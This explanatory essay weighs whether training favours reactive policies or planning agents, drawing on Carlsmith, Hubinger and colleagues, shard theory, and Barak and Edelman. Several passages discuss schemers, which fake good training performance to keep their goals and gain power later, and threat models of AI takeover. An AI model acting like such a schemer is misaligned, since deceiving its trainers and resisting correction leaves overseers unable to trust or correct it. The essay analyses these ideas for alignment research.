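# Does Occam's razor favour reactive policies over long-horizon planning agents?

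## Policies, planners and what "simple" means

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and one of its open questions is what kind of decision-maker training produces. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs score well. Nobody specifies how the network should arrive at those outputs, so two networks can earn the same scores even though one has learned a suitable reaction to each situation and the other plans towards a distant goal. Several writers have used Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, to try to predict which outcome is more likely, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

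A robot that delivers coffee in an office building could be built in two ways. One version stores a response for each junction of the corridors, such as turning left at the lifts or going straight on at the copying room. The other stores a map and a destination, and at each junction it works out the shortest route and takes the first turn. On an ordinary day, both take the same corridors to the same desk. Each is simpler in one respect, since the first needs no map or method of finding routes, and the second needs no stored response for each junction.

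### Reacting and planning

A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes and remembers to what it does. Both robots have one, and wherever they turn the same way, they have the same policy computed by different means. A *reactive policy* picks each action from the present situation without forecasting later consequences. A *planner* uses a world model to predict the consequences of its actions, then picks actions by comparing those predictions against a goal. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) assumes systems of roughly this planning kind and warns that the assumption is not harmless. Alignment researchers call a trained system a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches over options for those that score well on some internal objective.

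Whether a policy is reactive depends on the computation it performs while acting, not on how it was produced. *Agent Design Space* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023), part of an AI textbook, distinguishes the reasoning an agent does offline, before it has to act, from the reasoning it does online, between observing and acting. An engineer could run a route-finder overnight from every junction, store only the first turn of each route, and load that list into a robot. The robot would do no planning itself, even though producing the list took a lot of it. Training could in principle produce such a list too.

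The idea of doing without a model is older than modern machine learning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without any learned representation.

A *world model* is information from which one can predict how the environment changes after each action. Richens and colleagues define it formally as any approximation of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) whose error stays below some bound ε, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose a door is sometimes shut, so that a left turn at the lifts brings the robot to the kitchen 95 times in 100. A model with ε = 0.02 must then put that probability between 0.93 and 0.97. Registering "I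 am at the lifts" does not count as a world model, because it predicts nothing. Others use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. It adds that a model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, which would let the coffee robot's map leave out the carpets.

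An agent's *horizon* is how many steps ahead it considers consequences when choosing an action. Poole and Mackworth distinguish agents that don't plan, myopic agents that look one step ahead, and agents that plan for a fixed number of steps, until they reach a goal, or without end. Richens and colleagues define a related quantity, the *depth* of a goal, as the number of sub-goals an agent must achieve in order. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), treats depth as a measure of the horizon of reasoning that a goal requires, but the two numbers can differ widely. "Eventually reach Sam's desk" has depth one, even if there are thirty junctions on the way. "Fetch a cup, then fill it, then reach Sam's desk" has depth three, and might take five steps in a small kitchen.

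Few real systems would be purely reactive or purely planning. The robot can plan its deliveries in the morning and still need a quick reflex for when a person steps out of a doorway. Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where a goal is neatly separable from the machinery for achieving it, with a "messy" kind, where a tangle of local heuristics and impulses serves as both. He thinks the messy kind is quite likely.

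### Goals are a separate matter

A *fixed-goal agent* wants the same things in every context. Formally, it ranks outcomes s by one function U(s). An agent with *context-dependent goals* ranks them by U(s, c), where c is the situation in which it chooses, so its preference between two outcomes can reverse when c changes. Some alignment writing calls the fixed-goal agent "monomaniacal", which is slightly misleading because such an agent can want several things. For example, a robot that always weighs hot coffee against clean floors in the same proportion is a fixed-goal agent.

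Varied behaviour also does not show that goals vary. A delivery robot may head for its charger when the battery runs low only because a flat battery would stop the deliveries. In that case, its ranking of outcomes stays the same even though its actions change with the context.

Whether a system reacts or plans, and whether its goals stay fixed, are thus two questions, and all four combinations of answers exist.

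| | Same goal in every context | Goal changes with context |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactive policy** | A thermostat that switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is hot | A robot whose stored turns lead to the coffee machine by day and to the lost-property office after dark |
| **Planner** | A chess program that searches many moves ahead, always for a win | A satellite navigation device that computes a route to whatever address the driver entered last |

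In the reactive cases, "goal" describes where the responses lead, and the robot doesn't have to store the words "coffee machine". The navigation device resembles what Richens and colleagues call a goal-conditioned agent, whose policy takes the goal and the history of what has happened as inputs.

One could object that the device does have a fixed goal, which is to reach whatever address the driver entered. But any agent can be described this way, because including the context in the outcome turns every U(s, c) into a single fixed function. The distinction is therefore meaningful only after one has settled what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are places, there is a practical difference, because an agent with the fixed goal of reaching one address would have a reason to stop the driver from typing in another, and the navigation device would not.

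Context-dependent goals are also central to shard theory, a hypothesis about how reinforcement shapes values. According to the wiki entry *shard theory*, reinforcement strengthens the circuits that led to it, which makes them more likely to activate again on similar inputs. These circuits, or shards, need not be simple reflexes. In a large network, according to the entry, they can be sophisticated enough that their interactions are well described as negotiation. So a system could have goals that change with its situation and still plan for each goal while that goal is active.

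The argument that Occam's razor favours reactive policies compares a reactive system with shifting goals to a planner with a fixed goal. The reason it gives is that planning requires an accurate causal model of the world. That is relevant to whether a system plans, but not to whether a planner's goals stay fixed.

### Why the outcome matters

Suppose both coffee robots have a perfect record, and then builders put up a partition across the corridor by the lifts. The robot with stored responses turns left into the partition, while the robot with the map goes round it once it has registered the obstacle. If Sam instead moves to another floor, a planner with "room 12" as its fixed destination will still find its way around obstacles to room 12, but it will give the coffee to the wrong person.

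Reactive policies and planners fail in different ways in situations unlike those met in training, which researchers call *out of distribution*. A reactive policy may do something useless or harmful, but there is less reason to expect its errors to push toward the same outcome. A planner with a slightly wrong goal can make many competent moves toward that goal. Carlsmith is concerned with an extreme case that he calls a schemer, a system that scores well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Its training record could look just like that of a system with no such strategy. When the record fits both hypotheses equally well, the choice between them depends on what one believed before seeing it, and Occam's razor enters the dispute as a guide to those prior beliefs.

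### Occam's razor as a prior

A *simplicity prior* assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. In the standard version, a hypothesis whose shortest description is K bits long gets weight 2^(-K), so each additional bit halves the weight. This weight equals the chance of producing a given K-bit description by tossing a fair coin K times. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one, as probabilities must.

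Say that someone has watched a robot turn left at 39 junctions in a row. One hypothesis is "always turn left", with a description of 10 bits. A rival is "turn left, except at the fortieth junction", which takes 16. Both predict every turn so far, so the observations leave their relative standing untouched, and the prior decides:

2^(-10) / 2^(-16) = 2^6 = 64.

The odds favour the plain rule by 64 to 1, which gives it a probability of about 98.5 per cent if these are the only candidates. A right turn at the fortieth junction would refute the rule, however short it is, so the prior matters most for behaviour nobody has observed yet.

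These odds depend on the bit counts, which in turn depend on the description language. In a language with a short built-in word for "except at the fortieth junction", the rival might take 11 bits instead of 16, and the odds would drop to 2 to 1.

### Four measures of simplicity

The measure closest to the razor as just described is program length. Carlsmith calls it "re-writing simplicity" and attributes it to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. It is the length of the program needed to rewrite the algorithm that a network's parameters implement in a language such as Python. The theoretical ideal behind it is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. No general procedure can compute this length. The choice of machine changes it by at most a constant, because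 any such machine can imitate any other if given a suitable prefix. Theorists therefore often ignore the constant, but Carlsmith doubts that this is always justified. The example with the fortieth junction suggests why, since a shift of five bits changed the odds by a factor of 32.

He prefers to count the parameters that a network uses to encode the algorithm, which he calls "parameter simplicity". This avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language and measures a resource that training actually has to allocate. He leaves open how to do the counting.

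A third measure of simplicity is the share of possible networks that compute a given function, which can be estimated by drawing parameters at random many times. If one draw in 1,024 gives a network that always turns left, that function's share is 2^(-10), and the exponent can be read as a length of 10 bits. The Levin bound connects this share to program length. In Carlsmith's rough statement, the probability of drawing a function f at random is at most 2^(-K(f) + O(1)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on f. The bound implies that complicated functions are rare, but not that simple ones are common. Carlsmith also suspects that it may be nearly trivial, since any distribution allows short codes for its more probable members. He thinks experiments with practical measures of complexity are more informative. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt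 Occam's razor* (2023) belongs to this line of research.

The last consideration is the computation a system needs each time it acts. Researchers who study deceptive AI call this a *speed cost*, as opposed to the complexity cost of a long description, and one can be high while the other is low. A program that tries every route is only a few lines long, but with three ways onward at each junction and ten junctions to look ahead, it has to compare 3^10 = 59,049 routes, while the robot with the stored list makes one lookup. Better route-finding programs avoid most of this work but are somewhat longer. Carlsmith cautions that the two costs are not fully separate, because extra reasoning may also need extra machinery in the parameters, which would add to the length of the description as well as the computing time.

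Some discussions treat all such measures as more or less accurate estimates of one objective simplicity. Carlsmith calls this view "simplicity realism" and does not assume it. Without that assumption, the claim that planners are simpler is incomplete unless one specifies the measure.

### Two uses of the razor

Another, more serious ambiguity is between applying the razor to our hypotheses about what training does and claiming that training itself tends to select simple algorithms. Carlsmith insists on keeping these separate. He imagines a town of a thousand people, each equally likely to have committed a murder. "The murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" in the sense that it covers more people, about half the town. He calls this kind of simplicity trivial because it is just another name for prior probability, which makes simpler hypotheses likelier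 by definition, whereas Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent measure are also likelier.

An invented example shows how far the two uses can diverge. Suppose 1,000 different networks fit the training data equally well, of which 900 are planners with various goals and 100 are reactive policies. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the probability that it yields a planner is 90 per cent. That figure comes from counting networks and ignores the simplicity of their algorithms, so it holds even if every planner is a longer program than every reactive policy. Now suppose training favours short programs in proportion to 2^(-K), where K is program length in bits, and each planner is 5 bits longer than each reactive policy. Each planner is then 1/32 as likely as each reactive policy. The 900 planners together weigh about as much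 as 28 reactive policies, and the probability of a planner falls to 22 per cent.

The second figure also depended on the factual premise that training favours short programs at all. Carlsmith sees two ways in which something like this could be true of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the parameters in many small steps that each aim to improve the score. A simpler algorithm could leave more parameters free for other work and so raise the score. Or the method could favour simple functions regardless of the score, a tendency that researchers call *simplicity bias* and have tried to measure. Even if this bias is real, it might be easier to explain for beliefs than for goals. If simple models of the world do well because the world's patterns tend to be simple, a bias towards them makes a network more accurate. Carlsmith points out that goals normally have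 no true answer that such a bias would help the network to find.

The argument for reactive policies is not always clear about which sense of "simple" it uses. Calling the planner the more complex *hypothesis* sounds like a claim about our beliefs, but the reason given, that a planner needs a causal world model, is about the size of the algorithm.

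## The case that reactive policies are the simpler outcome

The argument for reactive policies began as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, who expect that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue a goal at odds with human interests and remove anyone who stood in its way. Proponents accept that such a system could outwit people, but they doubt that it would pursue the same goal for long enough to cause this catastrophe, because they see nothing in training that selects for a fixed goal.

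### Two agents on one route

Their central example has four states, A, B, C and D. Training rewards an agent for reaching D, and the best route from A runs through B and then C. Agent 1 wants to be at B when it is at A, at C when it is at B, and at D when it is at C. Agent 2 wants D the whole time and works out the route through B and C in advance. After enough training, both go from A to D without a mistake.

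Agent 1 and Agent 2 earn the same reward, which depends only on their moves, and an observer who saw only those moves couldn't tell them apart. Checking whether their behaviour is consistent doesn't distinguish them either. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that any observed behaviour fits some consistent preference ordering over whole histories, because one can always rank the history the agent chose above the ones it passed over. On that reading, Agent 1 prefers the history A, B, C, D to every other, and its preferences look as consistent as Agent 2's.

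Since performance doesn't separate the two, the proponents turn to Occam's razor. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Both agents score equally well in training, so the score gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.
2. Agent 2 plans, and planning requires an accurate causal model of the world.
3. The more distant the goal, the more complex that model has to be.
4. Agent 1 needs no understanding of distant consequences. It only has to react in the right way in each state.
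5. Agent 2 is therefore the more complex hypothesis, and Occam's razor favours Agent 1.

This is right in the four-state world. Agent 1 needs only three stored responses: from A go to B, from B go to C, and from C go to D. Agent 2 needs the equivalent three facts, that A leads to B, B to C and C to D, plus a goal and a procedure for chaining the facts together. But the opposing case starts from the fact that this example has only one destination and one route. If the destination changed every day, Agent 1 would need a new list for each one, while Agent 2 could keep using the same map.

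Step 3 is weaker than it looks. A world model, as defined earlier, forecasts one step, and a planner forecasts further by applying it repeatedly. The rules of chess are the same length whether a player thinks two moves ahead or twenty. Looking further ahead mainly adds computation time.

Forecasts must be more accurate over a longer horizon, but the extra accuracy adds little to the model's size. If each one-step forecast is right 99 times in 100 and errors are independent, a ten-step forecast is right about 90 per cent of the time and a hundred-step forecast about 37 per cent. For a hundred-step forecast to be right about 90 per cent of the time, each one-step forecast must be right 999 times in 1,000. Storing a number ten times more precisely takes about 3.3 extra bits, so a horizon ten times as long adds a few bits to each number in the model.

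A model grows much more when a distant goal involves new parts of the world. The coffee robot needs a map of the corridors to make today's delivery, but a robot that had to keep the office supplied with coffee for ten years would also need to know something about suppliers, prices and the landlord. Step 3 holds in cases like this, where the longer task also requires knowing about more of the world.

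Step 4 does not distinguish planning from having a fixed goal. Agent 1 wants to be at B. If B is one move away, a stored response is enough, but if it is thirty moves away, Agent 1 needs either thirty more stored responses or a plan for getting there. The example therefore describes an agent whose goals change, but does not show whether the agent plans.

Even the claim that Agent 1 lacks the goal D depends on what counts as having a goal. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* says that an agent has goal X if the most parsimonious explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve X. "It was heading for D" explains the moves more parsimoniously than a list of three separate wants, so by this definition both agents have the goal D, at least while they stay on the route. Occam's razor therefore favours Agent 2 if we apply it to explanations of the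 behaviour. It favours Agent 1 if we apply it to the machinery that produces the behaviour, which is how the five steps need to apply it.

The practical difference between the agents lies outside the training route. In an unfamiliar state E, Agent 2 should still try to reach D, while Agent 1 might act at random or extend its pattern of wants to E in some roughly predictable way. The proponents add that Agent 2 might also lose its goal there, since training never constrained what it wants at E. In their view, only examining the algorithm inside the network could show which kind of agent the network is.

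### How reinforcement could build the list

Agent 1 may seem an odd product of training, because it wants B even though only D earns a reward.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory offers an answer. In *ricraz's shortform*, the forum writer ricraz gives the theory's example of a baby with a reflex to grab and drink any juice it sees in front of it. One day the juice is behind the baby, and the baby happens to turn around. It sees the juice, the reflex makes it grab and drink, and the reward reinforces the turn as well as the grab. After many repetitions, the baby turns around whenever it thinks the juice is behind it.

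The route from A to D could form in the same backward order. Reinforcement first strengthens the move from C to D, which earns the reward directly. It then strengthens the move from B to C, because the agent has already learned a successful response at C, and finally the move from A to B. The agent never has to forecast D from A.

The baby example fits step 4 poorly, however. The baby can't see the juice behind it, so the heuristic "turn around" responds to its model of the room as well as to what it sees. According to the passage, such heuristics "become intertwined with the budding world model". The expectation that turning around will bring the juice into view is a small piece of a world model, though a belief about where the juice is predicts nothing by itself. Shard theory gives more support to the claim that learning *starts* with reactions to particular situations than to the claim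 that a capable learner can do without a model later on. If competence requires a model anyway, as Richens and colleagues argue, the planner's extra length consists only of its goal and its search procedure.

### Paying for the plan in advance

Beren Millidge gives another reason to expect reactive policies, based on computing requirements. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, he separates two versions of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. Orthogonality in design means engineers could build a highly capable AI to optimise for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. The second requires a system cleanly divided into parts, such as a world model, a planner and a measure of reward, so that one can replace the goal without changing the rest.

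Many trained systems have no such division. In model-free reinforcement learning, a network learns from the reward signal which actions to take, without a separate model of the environment. Millidge calls this *amortised* optimisation, by analogy with spreading a large payment over many years, and contrasts it with *direct* optimisation, which searches for a solution each time a problem comes up. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains that collecting good solutions and training a network on them takes more work at the start, but each later answer takes very little.

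Suppose that learning stored responses takes as much computation as 10 million lookups, and that each later decision takes one lookup. A planner that compares 59,049 routes for every decision, as in the earlier example with ten junctions, will have used more computation than the reactive policy by its 170th decision, even if acquiring its map took no computation. A robot that planned only once per delivery and made forty deliveries a day would pass that point on the fifth day.

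A learned policy achieves these savings by being less general than a planner. It can ignore every feature of the environment that doesn't affect its reward and exploit recurring patterns. But a policy that is optimal for one reward may do very badly under another, whereas a planner only needs a new goal. Millidge therefore sees a trade-off in which different designs suit different ranges of tasks.

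This is a good reason to expect training to produce policies that do much of their work without search, especially where a network has only a fixed amount of computation for each action. But it doesn't show that those policies are simpler in the sense relevant to Occam's razor, because they save computation time, and their stored solutions may take up far more space than the search they replace. Adding Millidge's point to the five steps therefore changes the measure of simplicity partway through the argument, unless one also argues that the prior should penalise computation time.

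Some defenders of this point hold that direct optimisation is limited in rich environments because search is inherently difficult, so better algorithms won't remove the limits. A reply in *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* observes that people are fairly good at direct optimisation when they want to be. It also cites MuZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead with a model it has learned. MuZero's parts are learned approximations, so it both amortises and plans. On this view, amortisation is a tool planners use, and a network full of learned responses that take little compute could still be steering towards an outcome.

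### What a longer plan is worth

If planning far ahead brought large rewards, training might favour it despite its complexity. Barak and Edelman doubt that the rewards are large. They grant that AI will surpass people in many technical fields and, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI that carries out strategies lasting years. But they claim that such a system would have no decisive advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks.

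Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. Forecasting errors grow with the horizon until they level off at what a simple rule of thumb could achieve. In weather forecasting, heavy computation beats simple methods by a wide margin over days, but the margin shrinks at longer horizons. They expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes also depend on many other agents who are hard to predict.

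If forecasts beyond some horizon are useless, training doesn't reward building the machinery for them, which helps the case for reactive policies. But it also weakens the case, because the model then doesn't have to keep growing as the goal gets more distant, contrary to step 3. Beyond that horizon, the best forecast is a rule of thumb, and Barak and Edelman themselves say that such rules need only a bounded level of skill. A planner with a very distant goal could use a detailed model for the next few weeks and a crude one for everything after that.

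They also offer evidence from human careers. On Swedish army entrance tests, male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that quick information processing matters less in jobs with longer horizons. The evidence is weak, because companies don't choose their executives by test score alone, experience counts for a great deal, and a test taken at about eighteen measures only some of the abilities that planning might draw on.

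Their argument about learning is stronger. If an agent gets its reward only after H steps, and each step carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with H. With a 10 per cent risk at each step, an untrained agent gets through ten steps about 35 times in 100, and through fifty steps about 5 times in 1,000. Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will train powerful systems on objectives that cover only a short span of actions. But the missing signal is just as much of a problem for an agent that has to learn a stored response for each of the fifty steps. The argument therefore counts against training on distant rewards, but it doesn't settle which kind of agent such training would produce where it succeeds.

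Training on short objectives may keep a model from developing distant goals. Barak and Edelman give the example of GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word fragment in human writing. If it were maximizing its total score over a long text of its own, it could print "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would score badly, but after ten or so the next "blah" would be almost certain, and the model could keep scoring well indefinitely. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. The example is convincing for a model that learned only from next-word prediction, but it is much weaker evidence about a system rewarded for the result of a long task.

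Barak and Edelman's use of "short-term" also covers more than reactive behaviour. They count winning a game of chess and designing a bridge as short-term goals, and reserve "long-term" for projects on the scale of running a country or taking over the world. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is therefore short-term in their sense. Their essay supports a limit on how far ahead it is useful to plan, and short-horizon planners stay within that limit as well as reactive policies do.

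*Two Tales of AI Takeover* raises similar doubts by looking at behaviour. It describes a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If the experimenter moves the rat six steps away, it will probably walk six steps rather than stop after three and paw the air. The rat is *internally coherent*, in that its parts work together towards one end. It would also be *behaviourally flexible* if it kept reaching the lever when someone put obstacles in its way. A system can have one property without the other. A cactus is coherent in that its spines serve its survival, but it is inflexible because it grows them even in a greenhouse, where no animal will bite it. A system whose goals kept changing would lack coherence, but it might still be very good at getting round obstacles to each goal.

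*Two Tales* expects AI training to produce systems that work towards some end and cope with difficulties on the way, as a language model does when it helps a user with a request. It doubts a further assumption that it calls Consequentialist Planning, which has two parts. The first is that training by default gives systems preferences that stay the same across contexts and extend beyond the training episode. The second is that the systems then plan to bring about whatever those preferences rank highly. Common stories of AI takeover depend on both parts, but competence at helping a user with a current request is not direct evidence for either.

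The same essay also describes a simplicity argument in favour of long horizons. Evan Hubinger and others have suggested that a goal with no time limit is simpler than one with a limit, because the limit is an extra clause. "Coffee on Sam's desk" is shorter than "coffee on Sam's desk, but only until six o'clock today". *Two Tales* criticises Hubinger's own defence of this idea as cursory, and the idea assumes that the system represents its goals as outcomes with restrictions attached. Still, it complicates step 3 further, because a longer horizon might add to a planner's model while shortening its goal, and the five steps count only the addition to the model.

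### Counting the possible goals

The proponents' second argument is about goals rather than planning. They argue that goals can depend on context in far more ways than they can stay fixed, so a system picked at random will almost certainly have goals that change.

Suppose a utility function gives each of S states one of v possible values. There are then v^S fixed functions. If there are C contexts, a context-dependent function gives a value to each combination of state and context, and there are v^(SC) of those. Take a robot that rates three places (the coffee machine, Sam's desk and the lost-property office) as good or bad, and may rate them differently by day and by night. With v = 2, S = 3 and C = 2, it has

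2^3 = 8 fixed functions, against 2^(3×2) = 64 context-dependent ones.

The 64 functions include the 8 fixed ones, since a function may happen to give the same ratings by day and by night. So one in eight is fixed. With ten contexts, the share falls to one in 134 million.

Real systems have many more contexts than that. The proponents count every distinct observation as a context, along with the system's memory and any hidden changes to its hardware. An agent with only two possible observations at each moment and twenty moments of memory would have 2^20 contexts, which is over a million. Fixed goals are still outnumbered if we count only the agent's favourite state, because with three states and two contexts there are three fixed favourites and nine pairs of favourites. Since training starts from randomly set parameters, the proponents conclude that a network begins with a heavy bias towards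 context-dependent goals, and that training for performance does little to remove it.

They also put the point geometrically, with an arrow at every possible state of the world showing where the agent would push things from there. For a fixed-goal agent, they say, all the arrows point uphill on a single landscape, so following them never leads in a circle. An agent that made paperclips up to some number, destroyed them and started again would go in circles. Arrows drawn at random will hardly ever all point uphill on one landscape. The picture is helpful, but it proves less than it seems to, because an agent with a fixed goal can also go in circles, as a night watchman does if he always wants every door checked within the hour.

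This argument is about whether goals stay fixed, while the five steps were about whether the system plans. The satellite navigation device described earlier is context-dependent, because its goal changes with the address the driver enters, but it still plans a route. So even if the count were decisive, it would favour planners with changing goals as much as reactive policies.

A more serious problem is that counting and Occam's razor pull in opposite directions. The larger class is larger because its members take more information to specify. Suppose a code spends one bit on saying whether a goal is fixed, and then one bit on each rating. A fixed goal takes 1 + 3 = 4 bits and a context-dependent one takes 1 + 6 = 7. Under the simplicity prior, each fixed goal gets weight 2^(-4) and each context-dependent goal gets 2^(-7). The totals are

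8 × 1/16 = 1/2 for the fixed goals, and 64 × 1/128 = 1/2 for the others.

The advantage in numbers is gone, and fixed goals come out slightly ahead, at 56 per cent, because 8 of the 64 longer descriptions are also fixed goals. Adding more contexts doesn't restore the advantage, since each function loses weight exactly as fast as the class grows. A language in which context-dependence took few symbols to express would give different figures, and some context-dependent goals are short, such as "the coffee machine by day, the lost-property office after dark". But someone who accepts the razor in step 5 can't also treat every utility function as equally likely.

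### Would the same count rule out learning?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have objected to counting arguments in general. Pope also helped develop shard theory, a main source for the view that goals depend on context. He and Belrose were responding to the claim that training will probably produce schemers because so many different goals could lead a system to scheme. They reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise, which is false.

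Suppose a network has learned to label photographs as "cat" or "no cat" and is then given ten new ones. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label them, all compatible with perfect performance in training, and only one gets every photograph right. If each way were equally likely, the network would average five correct labels, no better than chance. Trained networks routinely do much better, so training does not produce all the functions that fit the data with equal probability.

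The objection applies especially to the count of utility functions. An agent that wants D throughout training and something unrelated everywhere else is like a network that labels its training photographs correctly and guesses on the rest. Such agents vastly outnumber those that want D everywhere, just as such networks vastly outnumber those that label new photographs correctly, but the larger number of networks did not predict the outcome of training.

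Carlsmith has defended a modest form of counting argument against Belrose and Pope. He imagines that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing of Bob's tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. We then learn that for another leisure activity Bob played golf, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have misled us about the golf, but Carlsmith doesn't think this tells us much about the restaurant. Similarly, he argues, the fact that networks generalise needn't make it unreasonable to give some weight to counts when we don't know what training favours.

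He accepts that knowledge of Bob's tastes would quickly override the count, and he would welcome similar evidence about training. But we would then have to specify training's bias. For generalisation, the obvious candidate is a bias towards simple functions, which brings back the question of which goals and algorithms are simple.

Carlsmith's reply defends counting only as a default for people who have no view about what training prefers, so it doesn't help the proponents of reactive policies, who appeal to Occam's razor and therefore have such a view. Without the razor, they would still have to defend their choice of what to count. A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* counts something else and gets the opposite result. If a system in training has some long-term goal and realises that the goal is best served if the deployed system still has it, the system will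 perform well so that training leaves the goal alone. A very wide range of long-term goals would therefore lead to good performance, whereas only a narrow range of short-term goals would. The commenter counts only goals that would survive training, most of which are long-term, while the robot's 64 functions included every possible pattern of ratings, even those that would have made the robot deliver the coffee badly.

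## The case that planning is the shorter description

The opposing view concerns tasks more varied than the single route from A to D. On this view, when performing well takes a long list of reactions, a planner encodes that list more briefly, so Occam's razor favours the planner.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the first full statement of this view. It introduced the term mesa-optimizer and examined when training would produce one. It gave one argument about description length and another about where the work of finding good actions takes place.

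### A planner as a compressed policy

When a task requires a complicated policy, Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour a compressed version of it, because training tends to favour simple algorithms. A mesa-optimizer is a compressed version of the policy it carries out, since the network encodes a way of finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. Similarly, the phrase "the first thousand prime numbers" is much shorter than a list of those numbers, but the reader has to compute them.

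They illustrate this with a network that receives a maze as input and must output a path from start to finish. The network is trained on only one maze, which is long and complicated. Storing every turn of the correct path would take a long description, whereas a general method for finding paths through mazes has a fairly short one. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze.

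The network receives the maze's layout as input each time, so it doesn't have to store it. It needs only a few general facts, such as that walls block movement and that each step leads to a neighbouring square. Planning still requires a causal model, which is a premise of the argument for reactive policies, but most of the detail comes from the input. If the coffee robot sees only one junction at a time, however, it has to store the floor plan in order to plan, and it isn't obvious whether a map plus a route-finder is shorter than a list of turns.

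Compression also requires tasks to have something in common. Chess has far too many positions for a network to store a move for each, but a single strategy works well across all of them: search through possible continuations, using rules of thumb to decide which ones to examine. By contrast, a network that has to learn random labels for photographs must memorise them and gains nothing from search, because no general method would produce the right labels.

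Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect training to favour compression. Engineers often penalise complexity explicitly or make parts of a network share parameters. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without such measures. Finally, a network has a limited number of parameters, so training it to perform better pushes it to fit more skill into them.

Other defenders of the view appeal to the number of networks that implement each algorithm. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to take any value. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters with two possible settings each. If one algorithm fixes 100 of them, 2^900 networks implement it. If another fixes 110, only 2^890 do, so a random draw is 1,024 times as likely to produce the more compact algorithm. This is a good reason to expect compact algorithms, but it doesn't show that planners are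 the compact ones. One supporter found it intuitive that search with a simple objective takes less room in a network than a bundle of heuristics, but acknowledged knowing of no explicit evidence for this.

Evolution produced human brains that plan, but the pressure towards planning may be weaker in deep learning. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this creates pressure to compress the brain's structure. Deep learning has no such bottleneck because it adjusts each parameter directly.

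### Why varied tasks favour search

The other argument by Hubinger and colleagues concerns the work of finding a good policy, rather than the length of its description. They measure this work in bits of "optimization power", where each bit halves the set of candidates. Singling out one policy from 1,024 takes ten bits. Guaranteeing a given level of performance takes a minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply them by searching for good actions while it is running.

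Search at run time has one major advantage, which is that it only has to solve the problem at hand. Training has to prepare the network for every problem it might meet. Hubinger and colleagues express this with a toy model in which an environment contains several different task instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy:

x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

The symbols have the following meanings:

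- P is the total optimization power that training applies, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of task instances.
- x is the optimization power that the network's own search applies in each instance.
- f(x) is the optimization power that training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search.
- x* is the best amount of search. "Argmax over x" means the value of x that makes the expression after it as large as possible.

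The formula starts with the P bits available to training. Building the search uses f(x) of them, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning responses. Since no two instances share a policy, training has to divide these remaining bits among all N instances, giving each (P − f(x))/N. The network's search can apply all x bits to whichever instance it faces, so the total for each instance is (P − f(x))/N + x. By assumption, training arrives at the x that maximizes this total, with f(x) at most P.

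Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f, so this example uses f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. The total is then (10,000 − x²)/N + x. A small increase in x adds one bit of search per unit of x but removes 2x/N bits of tuning. These are equal when 2x/N = 1, so the total is largest at x = N/2. Because x² cannot exceed 10,000, the best x grows with N until N = 200, then stays at 100.

| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
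|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the total with ten instances, 40 per cent with a hundred, and all of it with two hundred or more.

The cap of 100 bits is unrealistically high if the network searches by brute force, because it would have to compare 2^100 options, more than 10^30. Hubinger and colleagues note that limited computing power would impose some maximum on x. If that maximum is 20 bits, or about a million options, search supplies 20 of 116 bits with a hundred instances and 20 of 29.6 bits with a thousand. Search still becomes the larger contributor, but only in more varied environments.

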